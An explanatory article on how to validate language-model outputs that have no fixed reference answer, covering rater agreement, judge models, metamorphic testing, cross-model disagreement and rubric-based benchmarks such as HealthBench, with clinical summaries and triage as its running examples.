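# Validating systems whose correct output has no fixed reference answer

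## What does it mean for an output to have no single correct answer?

Most tests compare a result with a stored answer, whether the tester is marking an exam, checking software or evaluating a blood test. This answer key, which machine-learning researchers often call a gold label, gives the single answer or rating that counts as correct for each item. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce their own, now do a great deal of work that has no answer key. A clinical summary, a legal memo, a review of research or a reply to a moral dilemma can be good in more than one form, and competent people differ over how good it is. Someone must still decide whether a system that writes such things is fit for use, and validation gathers the evidence for that decision.

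Discharge summaries show the difficulty. A hospital doctor writes one when a patient leaves, to describe the stay and set out next steps, such as medication changes and follow-up appointments. Language models can draft these summaries from the patient's notes, and an evaluator could use the doctor's summary in each past patient's file as the reference answer. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) examined how well the doctors' summaries serve that purpose. They had two language models write summaries from the notes for 200 admissions in MIMIC-III, a database of critical-care records. A third model then broke every summary, the doctors' and the models', into single facts and looked for each fact in the notes.

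The doctors' summaries contained 33,522 facts, but the notes supported only 6,301 of them (18.8%). The rest may have come from decisions on the day of discharge, conversations with the patient, or the doctor's own synthesis. A model that recovered every supported fact and wrote nothing false would therefore match less than a fifth of the facts in the doctors' summaries. The general-purpose model wrote 6,814 facts that the notes supported, and 3,574 of these did not appear in the doctors' summaries. Comparing the model's output with those summaries would count these 3,574 facts as departures, although some may be useful to the next doctor.

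Automatic similarity scores have the same problem. ROUGE-L, a standard measure, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Across the 200 admissions, its correlation for the general-purpose model was 0.49 with overlap on unsupported facts and 0.10 with overlap on supported facts. A higher ROUGE-L score was therefore weak evidence that the model had summarised the notes well. The exact figures depend on how finely the third model split the facts, but Dua and colleagues found the same asymmetry with two further models. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models*, a systematic review, also lists correlations of only 0.075 to 0.24 between three common similarity scores and clinicians' ratings of clinical summaries for completeness, correctness and conciseness.

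Some parts of such a document have a correct answer. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, Ganzinger and colleagues (2025) found that a model had got the patient's age wrong in a third of 25 German summaries, an error that anyone with the date of birth can confirm. There is no reference answer for the whole text or for whether it is good.

### Three situations

People use the phrase "no single correct answer" for three different situations, and a remedy that works in one can be useless in another.

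Several answers can be right at once. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) had ten specialists each write a short literature summary on a different question, and had three language models answer the same ten questions. Each specialist then read the four summaries for five of the other questions, without knowing who had written them, and chose a favourite. They chose the specialist's summary in 26 of 50 readings and a model's in the other 24. For correctness, the specialists' summaries averaged 9.14 out of 10 and those of the best model, Anthropic's Sonnet, 9.12. The gap in usefulness was wider, 8.14 against 7.34, and narrowly missed statistical significance, so the study does not show that the two were equally good. But an evaluator who used the specialist's summary as the answer key would have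 marked down summaries that other specialists preferred. The problem would be the answer key, and a reader who knows the field could still tell a good summary from a bad one.

In other cases, raters can disagree about the same output without either being mistaken, because the standard is open to interpretation. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of raters deciding whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may answer no, taking the word as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may answer yes, taking it as a slur from the Second World War.

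The framework traces such cases to two properties of the instructions. Instructions are ambiguous if they contain too little information to settle on one interpretation, and vague if they do not make clear where to draw the line. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, illustrate the difference with two words. "Harmful" is ambiguous because the harm could be physical, emotional or reputational. "Tall" is vague because, although it has one meaning, there is no particular height at which a person becomes tall. An evaluator can remove the ambiguity in "harmful" by specifying that only emotional harm counts, but the word is still vague, because somebody must decide how much distress amounts to harm. A rigid rule, such as requiring raters to label a comment derogatory whenever it contains a word from a fixed list, would remove the vagueness too, but Guerdan and colleagues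 point out that the ratings will mislead if the list is badly compiled.

Rating indeterminacy (called task indeterminacy in the 2024 framework) means that more than one rating of the same item is reasonable. It causes measured accuracy to understate true performance. Accuracy is usually measured as the probability that a system's response matches the gold label, whereas Guerdan and colleagues define true performance as the probability that the response is any of the valid ones. Suppose that 30 of 100 yes-or-no items admit both answers, and that a system answers all 100 acceptably. If its choices on those 30 items are unrelated to which answer most raters chose, it will match the gold label on about 15 of them, and its measured accuracy will be about 85%. The shortfall grows with the share of indeterminate items, as the framework's experiment on synthetic data confirmed. The framework covers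 only tasks with a fixed list of options, so it does not apply directly to a summary or a memo. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting each rater's response set, meaning all the ratings that the rater considers reasonable.

A right answer can also exist when nobody is able to check it. For example, a model might read a million lines of code and report that they contain no flaw an attacker could use. That report is either true or false, regardless of taste or interpretation, but reviewers who search for a month and find no flaw have not shown that there is none. It would be a mistake here to accept several answers or to treat reviewers' conflicting views as equally reasonable. When human judgement of the output is systematically wrong, and not merely uncertain, the task is hard to supervise.

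An evaluator can face all of these situations with a single document. Two discharge summaries of very different length may both serve the next doctor well. Whether a summary that omits a small dose change is "complete" depends on where one sets the threshold. There is a fact about whether the patient had stopped taking a medicine at home before admission, but it may not be in any record.

### Varying output is a separate matter

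A system is non-deterministic if it can give different outputs for the same input. A language model produces text piece by piece, normally choosing each piece at random from the more likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always takes the most likely candidate and, apart from small technical effects, gives the same output for the same input. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, lists non-determinism and the existence of several valid responses as separate properties of language models, and either can occur without the other. For example, a model asked for 17 × 23 at a high temperature may write "391" one time and a full worked multiplication the next, but a few lines of code can check both.

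Setting a model's temperature to zero makes a test easier to repeat, but it does not determine what a good output would be. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) used a temperature of zero to generate one summary for each of 292 cases at a Dutch academic hospital. Variation in wording did not complicate the test, but there was still no reference answer to score the summaries against. The doctors' own versions ranged from 40 to 966 words. The researchers therefore had eight clinicians rate the AI and physician versions without knowing which was which, with two clinicians rating each pair.

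### Test oracles and programs without them

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. A test oracle is whatever determines whether a test passed: a stored answer, a rule or a person. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. The paper formally defines an oracle as a function that takes a record of what the tester did to the system and then observed, and returns true or false. The function is partial, so it may return no verdict for some records.

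The simplest oracle is an answer key, which returns true when the output equals the stored answer. Other oracles accept many outputs. If a program must return any factor of 91 other than 1 and 91, both 7 and 13 pass, and a tester can confirm either by division without a stored answer. Having several right answers is therefore not a problem as long as someone can state a rule that identifies them, but nobody has such a rule for a good discharge summary.

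Barr and colleagues also define an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right verdict but which testers can know only in trivial cases. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. These definitions let us describe the three situations more exactly. When there are several right answers, a stored summary used as a key may be sound but is badly incomplete, because it rejects every other good summary. When the standard is vague or contested, there is no single ground truth for judging whether an oracle is sound or complete. When nobody can check the answer, the ground truth exists, but testers have no usable oracle that approximates it.

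In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the classic account of testing without an oracle, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker questioned the assumption that a tester can routinely tell whether an output is correct. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if finding the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Some of these programs were written to find an answer that people did not already have. Others produce so much output that nobody can verify all of it. She also described a case in which testers are confident about the correct output but mistaken.

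A "non-testable" program can still be usefully tested. Metamorphic testing, for example, checks relations between outputs. One of the remedies Weyuker discussed is the pseudo-oracle, a second program that other people write independently to the same specification. Testers run both programs and investigate wherever the outputs differ. However, both programs may contain the same mistake and agree on a wrong output. Most of Weyuker's cases also have a right answer. Two independent versions of an essay or a summary will differ even when both are good, so a tester learns very little from comparing them.

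When no automatic oracle is adequate, Barr and colleagues observe, the last source of a verdict is a human being.

### Graders and how far they agree

Human graders usually work with a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points attached. Increasingly, the grader is a judge model, a language model that grades another system's outputs. In either case, the evaluator needs to know how reliable and how valid the grades are. Reliability is how closely repeated gradings of the same output agree, whether they come from different graders or from the same grader on different days. Validity is how well a grade measures the quality it is meant to measure.

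Raw agreement is a poor measure of reliability, because graders who pass nearly everything will agree often by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two graders would agree if each kept their overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. Suppose two graders assess two batches of 100 summaries and agree on 90 in each batch. Most summaries pass in the first batch, and about half pass in the second. In both batches, each grader passes five summaries that the other fails.

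| | Most pass | Half pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 85 | 45 |
| Both graders fail | 5 | 45 |
| Graders differ | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the batch where most pass, each grader passes 90 summaries and fails 10. By chance, both would pass a summary with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. The graders' actual agreement is 0.08 higher, out of a possible 0.18, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. In the other batch, each grader passes 50, chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

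Some statisticians consider the low value of 0.44 for the first batch unfair to the graders, and other coefficients estimate chance agreement differently. Mehri and colleagues, whose ratings clustered near the top of the scale, used Gwet's AC2. AC1, the simplest coefficient in that family, gives 0.88 for the first batch, where most pass, and 0.80 for the other. The same hundred pairs of grades can therefore yield 0.44 or 0.88, depending on the coefficient, so a published agreement figure means little unless readers know which coefficient was used and how the scores were distributed.

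For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the items graded rather than from the graders or noise. When the ICC is near 0, one can learn almost nothing about an item from its score.

### Agreement without validity

Graders can have a perfect kappa and still give many wrong grades. Suppose two doctors check the medication section of 100 summaries against the same outdated dosage table. Their verdicts always match and kappa is 1, but they pass every summary that repeats the outdated dose.

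The Dutch study may have a milder version of this problem. Agreement on correctness was very high, with an AC2 of 0.93 for the model's summaries, but the clinicians rated the texts without access to the full patient record. They could notice an implausible statement or a conflict between the two versions, but would have had difficulty catching an invented detail that sounded reasonable. The 0.93 is therefore good evidence that the clinicians applied the scale similarly, but weaker evidence that the summaries were true. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both the doctors and the model, yet both reviewers said they would trust the doctors' summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in only 85.3%. Either the three rated qualities omit something that clinicians care about, or, as Mehri and colleagues suggest, some raters recognised the model's style and trusted it less.

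Judge models provide a harder test, because experts can catch what the judges miss. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) had two small judge models look for hallucinations, meaning invented or distorted content, in summaries of health records. Experts had found nine in one set, but each judge found only two, so the judges gave the same wrong verdict on at least five. Nine cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that two graders can agree on a wrong verdict.

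*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a problem that also threatens Weyuker's pseudo-oracle. When a judge model's own answer serves as the standard, and the judge makes the same mistake as the system under test, it marks the mistake as correct. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten judge models had an average correlation of 0.21, and the ten together carried about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for equally correlated votes gives the same result, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. Changing the type of grader may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of automatic judge and found that they agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Re-running one judge does not help much either, since a model can be wrong in the same way on every run (*Reliability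 of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, 2026).

The usual check on validity is comparison with human marks, but this can mislead if the evaluator looks only at averages. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 marks, and a grader awards exactly those marks in reverse order. The mean and spread are correct, but the best essay gets the lowest mark. Something close to this occurred with real physics essays. When the researchers showed judge models sample essays with their marks, the models' average moved close to the human average, but agreement on which essays were better stayed near zero. If the human markers themselves disagree about the order of the essays, agreement with them cannot establish that a judge model has the order right.

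*Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends keeping a small set of trusted examples, on which an evaluator can measure both accuracy and shared errors. This is good advice wherever someone can say with authority which verdicts are correct. A hospital, for example, can use its own records to build such a set for patients' ages or listed doses. But trusted verdicts on the overall quality of a summary are themselves graders' judgements, so their validity needs evidence too.

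## What can be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

A tester who does not know the right output may still know how two outputs should relate. Suppose a program reports that the shortest route from A to B through a large network of two-way roads is 52 kilometres. To confirm this figure directly, the tester would have to rule out every other route. But the shortest route from B to A must be the same length, so if the program gives 49 kilometres for the return journey, at least one answer is wrong.

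*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced a method for deriving new tests from those that reveal no error, which testers usually set aside. The method assumes that the program still contains a fault that the first test missed. The report illustrates this with the shortest-path problem. If the program's route from A to B passes through C, for instance, the shortest distances from A to C and from C to B must add up to the length of the whole route.

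A metamorphic test has four steps:

1. Choose a relation that must hold between the outputs of a correct system.
2. Take one input, the source input, and transform it into a follow-up input.
3. Run the system on both.
4. Compare the outputs. If the relation does not hold, the test fails.

Writing f for the system, x₁ for the source input and x₂ for the follow-up, the relation has the form

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

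For the road network, R_in means that x₂ is x₁ with its two ends swapped, and R_out means that f(x₁) = f(x₂). The relation acts as the test oracle. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, defines such a relation as a necessary condition. Every correct system satisfies it, but some faulty ones do too. A program that answered "10 kilometres" for every pair of places would always pass the swapping test but would fail the test that adds two legs of the journey, which is a good reason to use several relations.

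### A triage question, changed twice

To test a language model that advises patients on how urgently they need care, a tester might start with this message: "I'm 52 and I've had a mild headache since lunch. Paracetamol helps. Do I need to see a doctor?" The tester then rewords the message but keeps every fact: "Mild headache since lunchtime, better with paracetamol. I'm 52. Should I get seen?" The advice should stay the same. In a second follow-up, the tester adds a symptom to the original message: "For the past hour my speech has been slurred." Slurred speech can be a sign of a stroke, so the advice must become more urgent. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier framework, CheckList, in which the first kind of test is called an invariance test and the second a directional expectation test.

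The replies will differ in wording, so the tester sorts each one into a level of urgency and compares the levels. Three imaginary systems might respond as follows:

| | Original message | Reworded | Slurred speech added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Home care | Routine appointment | Emergency care | Fails the rewording test |
| System 2 | Home care | Home care | Home care | Fails the added-symptom test |
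| System 3 | Home care | Home care | Routine appointment | Passes both |

The test shows that System 1 has a fault, but not where the fault is. If only one level of care is right for this headache, at least one of the first two replies is wrong. If both levels are reasonable, each reply is acceptable by itself, and the fault is that irrelevant wording changed the advice. System 3 passes both tests even though its last reply is dangerous. The tester could catch this error by requiring emergency care whenever a patient has slurred speech, but that amounts to writing an answer key for that symptom.

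Researchers have made both kinds of change to medical questions. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, altered the gender or tone of patients' descriptions and compared five models with physicians on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the patient needed a visit. Taking the physicians' majority view as correct, GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original cases and physicians on 90.5%. A more colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about ten percentage points. Since a rewrite might have changed something clinically relevant, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. In those cases, averaged over all the kinds of rewrite, physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and two smaller models' fell by 13.0 and 14.2. All five models are old, so the sizes of these effects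 may not apply to current ones.

Changing a decisive fact has caused more trouble, even in newer models. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 89 pairs of questions for *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*. In each pair, one change to the patient's details determines whether a drug-safety rule applies. On average, the 28 models tested answered both questions correctly in 20.0% of pairs, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.3%. This test is stricter than a metamorphic test because both answers must match an answer key.

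One of the rules lowers the dose of the painkiller tramadol for older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL/min. For a patient with a clearance of 52, one model wrote that none of the listed drugs needed a reduction, but still chose tramadol. As in this example, when models wrongly kept a warning that no longer applied, their explanations usually mentioned the changed fact. Models were also better at raising a warning (57.7% correct) than at withdrawing one (37.1%), so a tester should remove decisive symptoms as well as add them.

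Both kinds of test depend on a valid follow-up input, and models are unreliable at writing these. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models produced 900 edits meant to change the correct answer to a clinical question while altering the question as little as possible. Of these, 74.7% were invalid, most often because the correct answer stayed the same. A tester using such an edit would record a failure when the system had correctly kept the same advice. For *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a physician who had not seen the models' outputs compared all 60 reworded cases with the originals. This takes expert time, but it is a narrower task than deciding the best reply to each case.

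### Half a million tests

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers, covering 24 language tasks, and implemented 36 of them. They ran about 560,000 tests on three models (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2) across four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things.

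The average failure rate was 18%. It ranged from 0% to 80% across relations, and from 12% for question answering to 32% for naming relations. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the three models, 14%.

The researchers examined more than 900 of these failures by hand and judged about 38% to be false alarms. They drew equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share across the whole run may be different. The most common cause was the transformation. For example, a simulated typing error turned "capital" into "apitpul" and made the question hard to understand. Other false alarms came from the comparison, as when the software counted "son" and "successor" as a contradiction, although both describe how Charles II was related to Charles I. A metamorphic test doesn't need a stored answer, but somebody still has to decide when two answers are equivalent.

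The datasets came with answer keys, so Cho and colleagues could also count the wrong answers that the tests missed. In about 27% of all tests, the relation held although the answer to the source input was wrong. The figures are clearest for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, because every answer is one of three labels and the comparison is exact. The source answer was wrong in 29% of those tests, but the relation failed in only about a fifth of the tests with wrong source answers. A model that gets a sentence wrong tends to get its paraphrase wrong in the same way, which a consistency test cannot detect.

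Despite the false alarms, the tests can be useful for tracking changes. Terragni suggests running the same set of tests whenever the model or its instructions change and checking whether the failure rate shifts. Many of the false alarms will occur both before and after the change, so they matter less for this purpose.

### Rules for a single output

Some requirements apply to one output at a time. A literature review must not cite a paper that does not exist, and a treatment plan must not include a drug that is unsafe for the patient. Software can check many such rules by looking things up. Chen and colleagues discuss an earlier tool of this kind, the program checker, and note that it may accept a wrong output, although any output it rejects is definitely wrong.

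Invented citations are common enough to be worth checking for. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in which the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. Searching a database for each cited title will find many of these references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) did this on a large scale and describes its counts as a probable lower bound because the matching was lenient. But a reference without a match may be real and missing from the database, so a person has to check what the software flags.

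A fabricated citation is harder to catch when the paper is real and its details are correct, but it does not support the claim. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) places this case at the top of its three levels of fabrication. An existence check passes every such citation. To catch them, someone must read the paper, or software must compare its text with the claim.

A rule against recommending a drug must state when it applies. A checker that flagged tramadol for anyone with reduced kidney function would make the same mistake as the model in the example above. It needs the kidney function threshold of 30 and the patient's latest result, which may not be in the record. A system can also satisfy every such rule by never recommending a drug.

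### Running the same system again

A metamorphic test can fail by chance because a language model's output varies, so Zheng and colleagues recommend repeating each test and comparing the distributions of outputs. Cho and colleagues re-ran 99,099 failed tests nine more times and found that 28% failed in all ten runs and 62% failed in at least six. They concluded that random variation was not a major concern, but 38% of the tests failed in half the runs or fewer. Repetition also did little to separate real faults from false alarms, since 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms recurred in all ten runs. A false alarm can recur because its cause, such as a garbled question, is the same in every run.

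A model can give consistent answers that are unsafe. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of symptoms in Japanese and recorded what it advised the patient to do. In the urgent cases, such as a sudden severe headache or swollen lips with throat discomfort, the right action was nearly always to go to an emergency department or call an ambulance. On average, about 45% of runs gave the most common answer for their case at a temperature of 1, and more than 90% did at a temperature of 0. But in the urgent cases, every recommendation at 0 and nearly all of those at 1 were too weak, and the usual advice for the sudden headache was self-care.

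A repeated-run test would therefore have favoured the version at zero, although neither version was safe. Harada based the standard on published triage literature, without having clinicians judge the cases, and included only six urgent scenarios. Still, recommending self-care for a sudden severe headache is a clear error.

### Disagreement between models

A second system may expose an error that the first one repeats every time, provided that it does not make the same error. This was the idea behind Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, and Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, adapted it to language models. One model answers a question. A second model then processes the question and the answer together, without writing anything, and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. From these probabilities the researchers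 compute the cross-model perplexity:

CMP = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log pₜ )

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the probability that the second model gives to token t. If every token has a probability of 0.5, CMP is 2. If every probability is 0.01, CMP is 100, and the answer is more likely to be wrong. A companion measure, cross-model entropy, captures how uncertain the second model is at each position, whichever token the first model chose.

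Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven small open models on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), TriviaQA (factual questions, with or without a passage to consult) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages for pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points, and includes two signals that take more compute for comparison.

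| Signal of error | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Second model writes a different answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Spread of meaning in ten answers from the first model | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Across the MMLU pairs, cross-model perplexity scored 0.727 on average, compared with 0.595 for the first model's uncertainty about its own answer. The gain comes from confident errors, where the first model's uncertainty is low but the second model assigns the answer a low probability. On TriviaQA without a passage, the first model's own uncertainty was the better signal, scoring 0.779 compared with 0.750 for cross-model perplexity.

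How well the comparison works depends on the task. An MMLU answer is short and fixed, so any disagreement is concentrated in very few tokens. The second model did not need to be more accurate than the first, apparently because models from different families make different mistakes. On TriviaQA, the second model has to know facts that the first lacks, and the signal was stronger when the second was much more accurate. It can also give a low probability to a right answer in unfamiliar wording. A GSM8K answer includes the working, so one wrong step may have little effect on an average over the whole text. Comparing only the final answers avoids this problem and raises the AUROC to 0.898, but the second model then has to solve every problem itself.

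The signal can also fail completely. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.847. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to shared gaps in knowledge, much like the shared errors among judge models.

All of these benchmarks have answer keys, which are needed to calculate an AUROC. The evidence for open-ended work is therefore indirect, and there are reasons to expect weaker results there. Good discharge summaries differ, so a second model may give a low probability to a good sentence. A summary also has no final answer to compare, and comparing final answers gave the best signal on GSM8K. Disagreement is probably more useful for single facts. If two models read the same notes and report different doses of a drug, at least one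 has probably made an error, and a reviewer knows which line of the record to check.

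## How well does grading against a written rubric work?

A discharge summary can pass every consistency test and rule check and still be of little use to the next doctor. To grade an output as a whole, evaluators usually turn to a rubric. Experts in the task write criteria for each item, covering what a good output should include and what it should avoid, and attach positive or negative points to each one. The grader, a person or a judge model, then marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is

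score = (sum of the points for every criterion met) / (sum of all the positive points)

Suppose a patient writes that a wasp has stung them, their lips are swelling and they are struggling to breathe. A system replies that they should go to the emergency department at once, use their adrenaline injector if they have one, and drive themselves to save time. Two graders might mark this reply as follows:

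| Criterion | Points | Careful grader | Careless grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to get emergency care at once | +10 | Met | Met |
| Tells them to use an adrenaline injector if they have one | +5 | Met | Met |
| Warns that symptoms can return after they ease | +5 | Not met | Not met |
| Tells them to drive themselves to hospital | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | 7/20 = 0.35 | 15/20 = 0.75 |

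For a negative criterion, "met" means that the reply contains the fault. The careless grader overlooked one sentence, and the score more than doubled.

The points also determine how the rubric weighs one quality against another, sometimes without anyone intending it. If the reply had also warned about returning symptoms, it would have scored 12/20 = 0.60, despite telling someone who may faint to drive. A safe reply that only told the patient to get emergency care would have scored 0.50.

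### HealthBench

OpenAI used this kind of scoring in HealthBench, a test of health advice released in May 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), OpenAI built the test with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries, and each of its 5,000 conversations has its own physician-written rubric. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, or nearly ten per conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, marks the responses.

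OpenAI compared the judge with physicians on a separate set of verdicts, which *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes in detail. In this set, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one response with one of 34 criteria that recur across many conversations.

The measure of agreement was macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". For "met", precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physician agrees with, and recall is the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the judge also gives. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Like kappa, macro F1 is useful when most verdicts go one way, which is why *LiveMedBench* (2026) also uses it. In the HealthBench data, 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", so a judge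 that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time. Its macro F1 would be only about 0.44, the average of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met".

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, agreeing with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The physicians had disagreed among themselves in 22.5% of the cases. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the check with Google's Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

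A judge model can therefore apply these 34 criteria about as well as another physician would. This is weaker evidence that it can apply the criteria physicians wrote for a single conversation. Agreement between physicians is also not a demanding standard. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians marking the same 911 criteria agreed on 75.6%, with a kappa of 0.51. The choice of judge also affects the scores. When *MeditronFO* compared its own grading of one model with OpenAI's, the gap between the scores varied with the type of criterion, so no single correction would make them comparable.

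In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which tests replies to questions from clinicians. It has 525 cases (*InclusionMed*, 2026), and its score adjusts for length because long answers can sway automatic graders. According to OpenMFM's teaching slides, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least three physicians reviewed every example, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-5.4 does the grading.

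The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI's product scored 59.0 out of 100, while physicians who wrote their own answers with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The physicians' score is hard to interpret because physicians also wrote the rubrics. The physicians' answers may have omitted things that matter to patients, or the rubrics may list more than a busy colleague needs. To find out, someone would have to check whether meeting each criterion the physicians missed would have changed anyone's care.

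### From a score to a pass

An average score is enough to compare systems, but to approve one, an evaluator has to decide which outputs are acceptable. In the Research track of the *FrontierScience* test (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), each problem has a rubric worth 10 points, and an answer passes if it earns at least 7. Forty-five scientists wrote the problems, which a PhD researcher might meet during a project and which should take at least three to five hours to solve. At least two other experts reviewed each problem, and the writer and reviewer discarded it if they could not settle a disagreement.

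The rubrics give partial credit. In a chemistry problem about ring-shaped molecules called phthalocyanines, an answer earns a full point for explaining why the traditional one-step synthesis gives chemists little control over certain positions in the ring, and half a point for mentioning only that traditional methods have limits. GPT-5 grades the answers. In January 2026 the best models passed 25% of the Research problems, while GPT-5.2 answered 77% of the test's short-answer Olympiad problems correctly. Newer models have since scored higher, but the method is still in use.

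If the pass mark is 7 out of 10, an answer could lose three points for its conclusion and still pass, while another could reach the right conclusion but fail by losing four points for sketchy working. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria per case, gives an answer no credit until it covers a minimum share of the criteria, which physicians helped to set. This stops a system from collecting marks for a few easy points, but a fatal omission can still count the same as a trivial one.

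A Polish experiment described in Nagl's (2026) review of legal grading, *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, suggests that the danger is real. Researchers had a language model write three judgments for the exam that admits members to Poland's appeals board for public procurement. A judge model, given the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored them 85 to 90 out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl recommends that examiners define such errors in advance and deduct points or lower the grade for them, but notes that nobody has tested whether this would have changed the judge model's marks. In the wasp example, the equivalent rule would fail any reply that tells the patient to drive, but it would only help if the grader noticed that instruction.

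### Criteria or an official answer?

Many criteria contain part of an answer key. For example, a FrontierScience criterion can require a particular equation, so the grader only has to look for it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) separates rubrics into their parts to test how much of their value comes from such content.

Lin had two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Lin added a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers, then had each of the six model configurations grade each question on all eight sheets three times, for a total of 3,456 grades. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges for only 0.2%. Larger and more expensive judges gave much the same scores.

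For 12 of the questions, Lin then repeated the grading with parts of the rubric missing. The table shows how this affected the average score and reliability, as measured by the ICC.

| What the judge had | ICC | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 of full marks |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 of full marks |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability. Removing the official answer as well made the judges more generous and less able to tell answers apart. They could still do so on a mathematics question and one civics question, both of which they could work out themselves. On questions where the judges needed the official answer, the spread of scores between answers shrank to about a third of what it had been.

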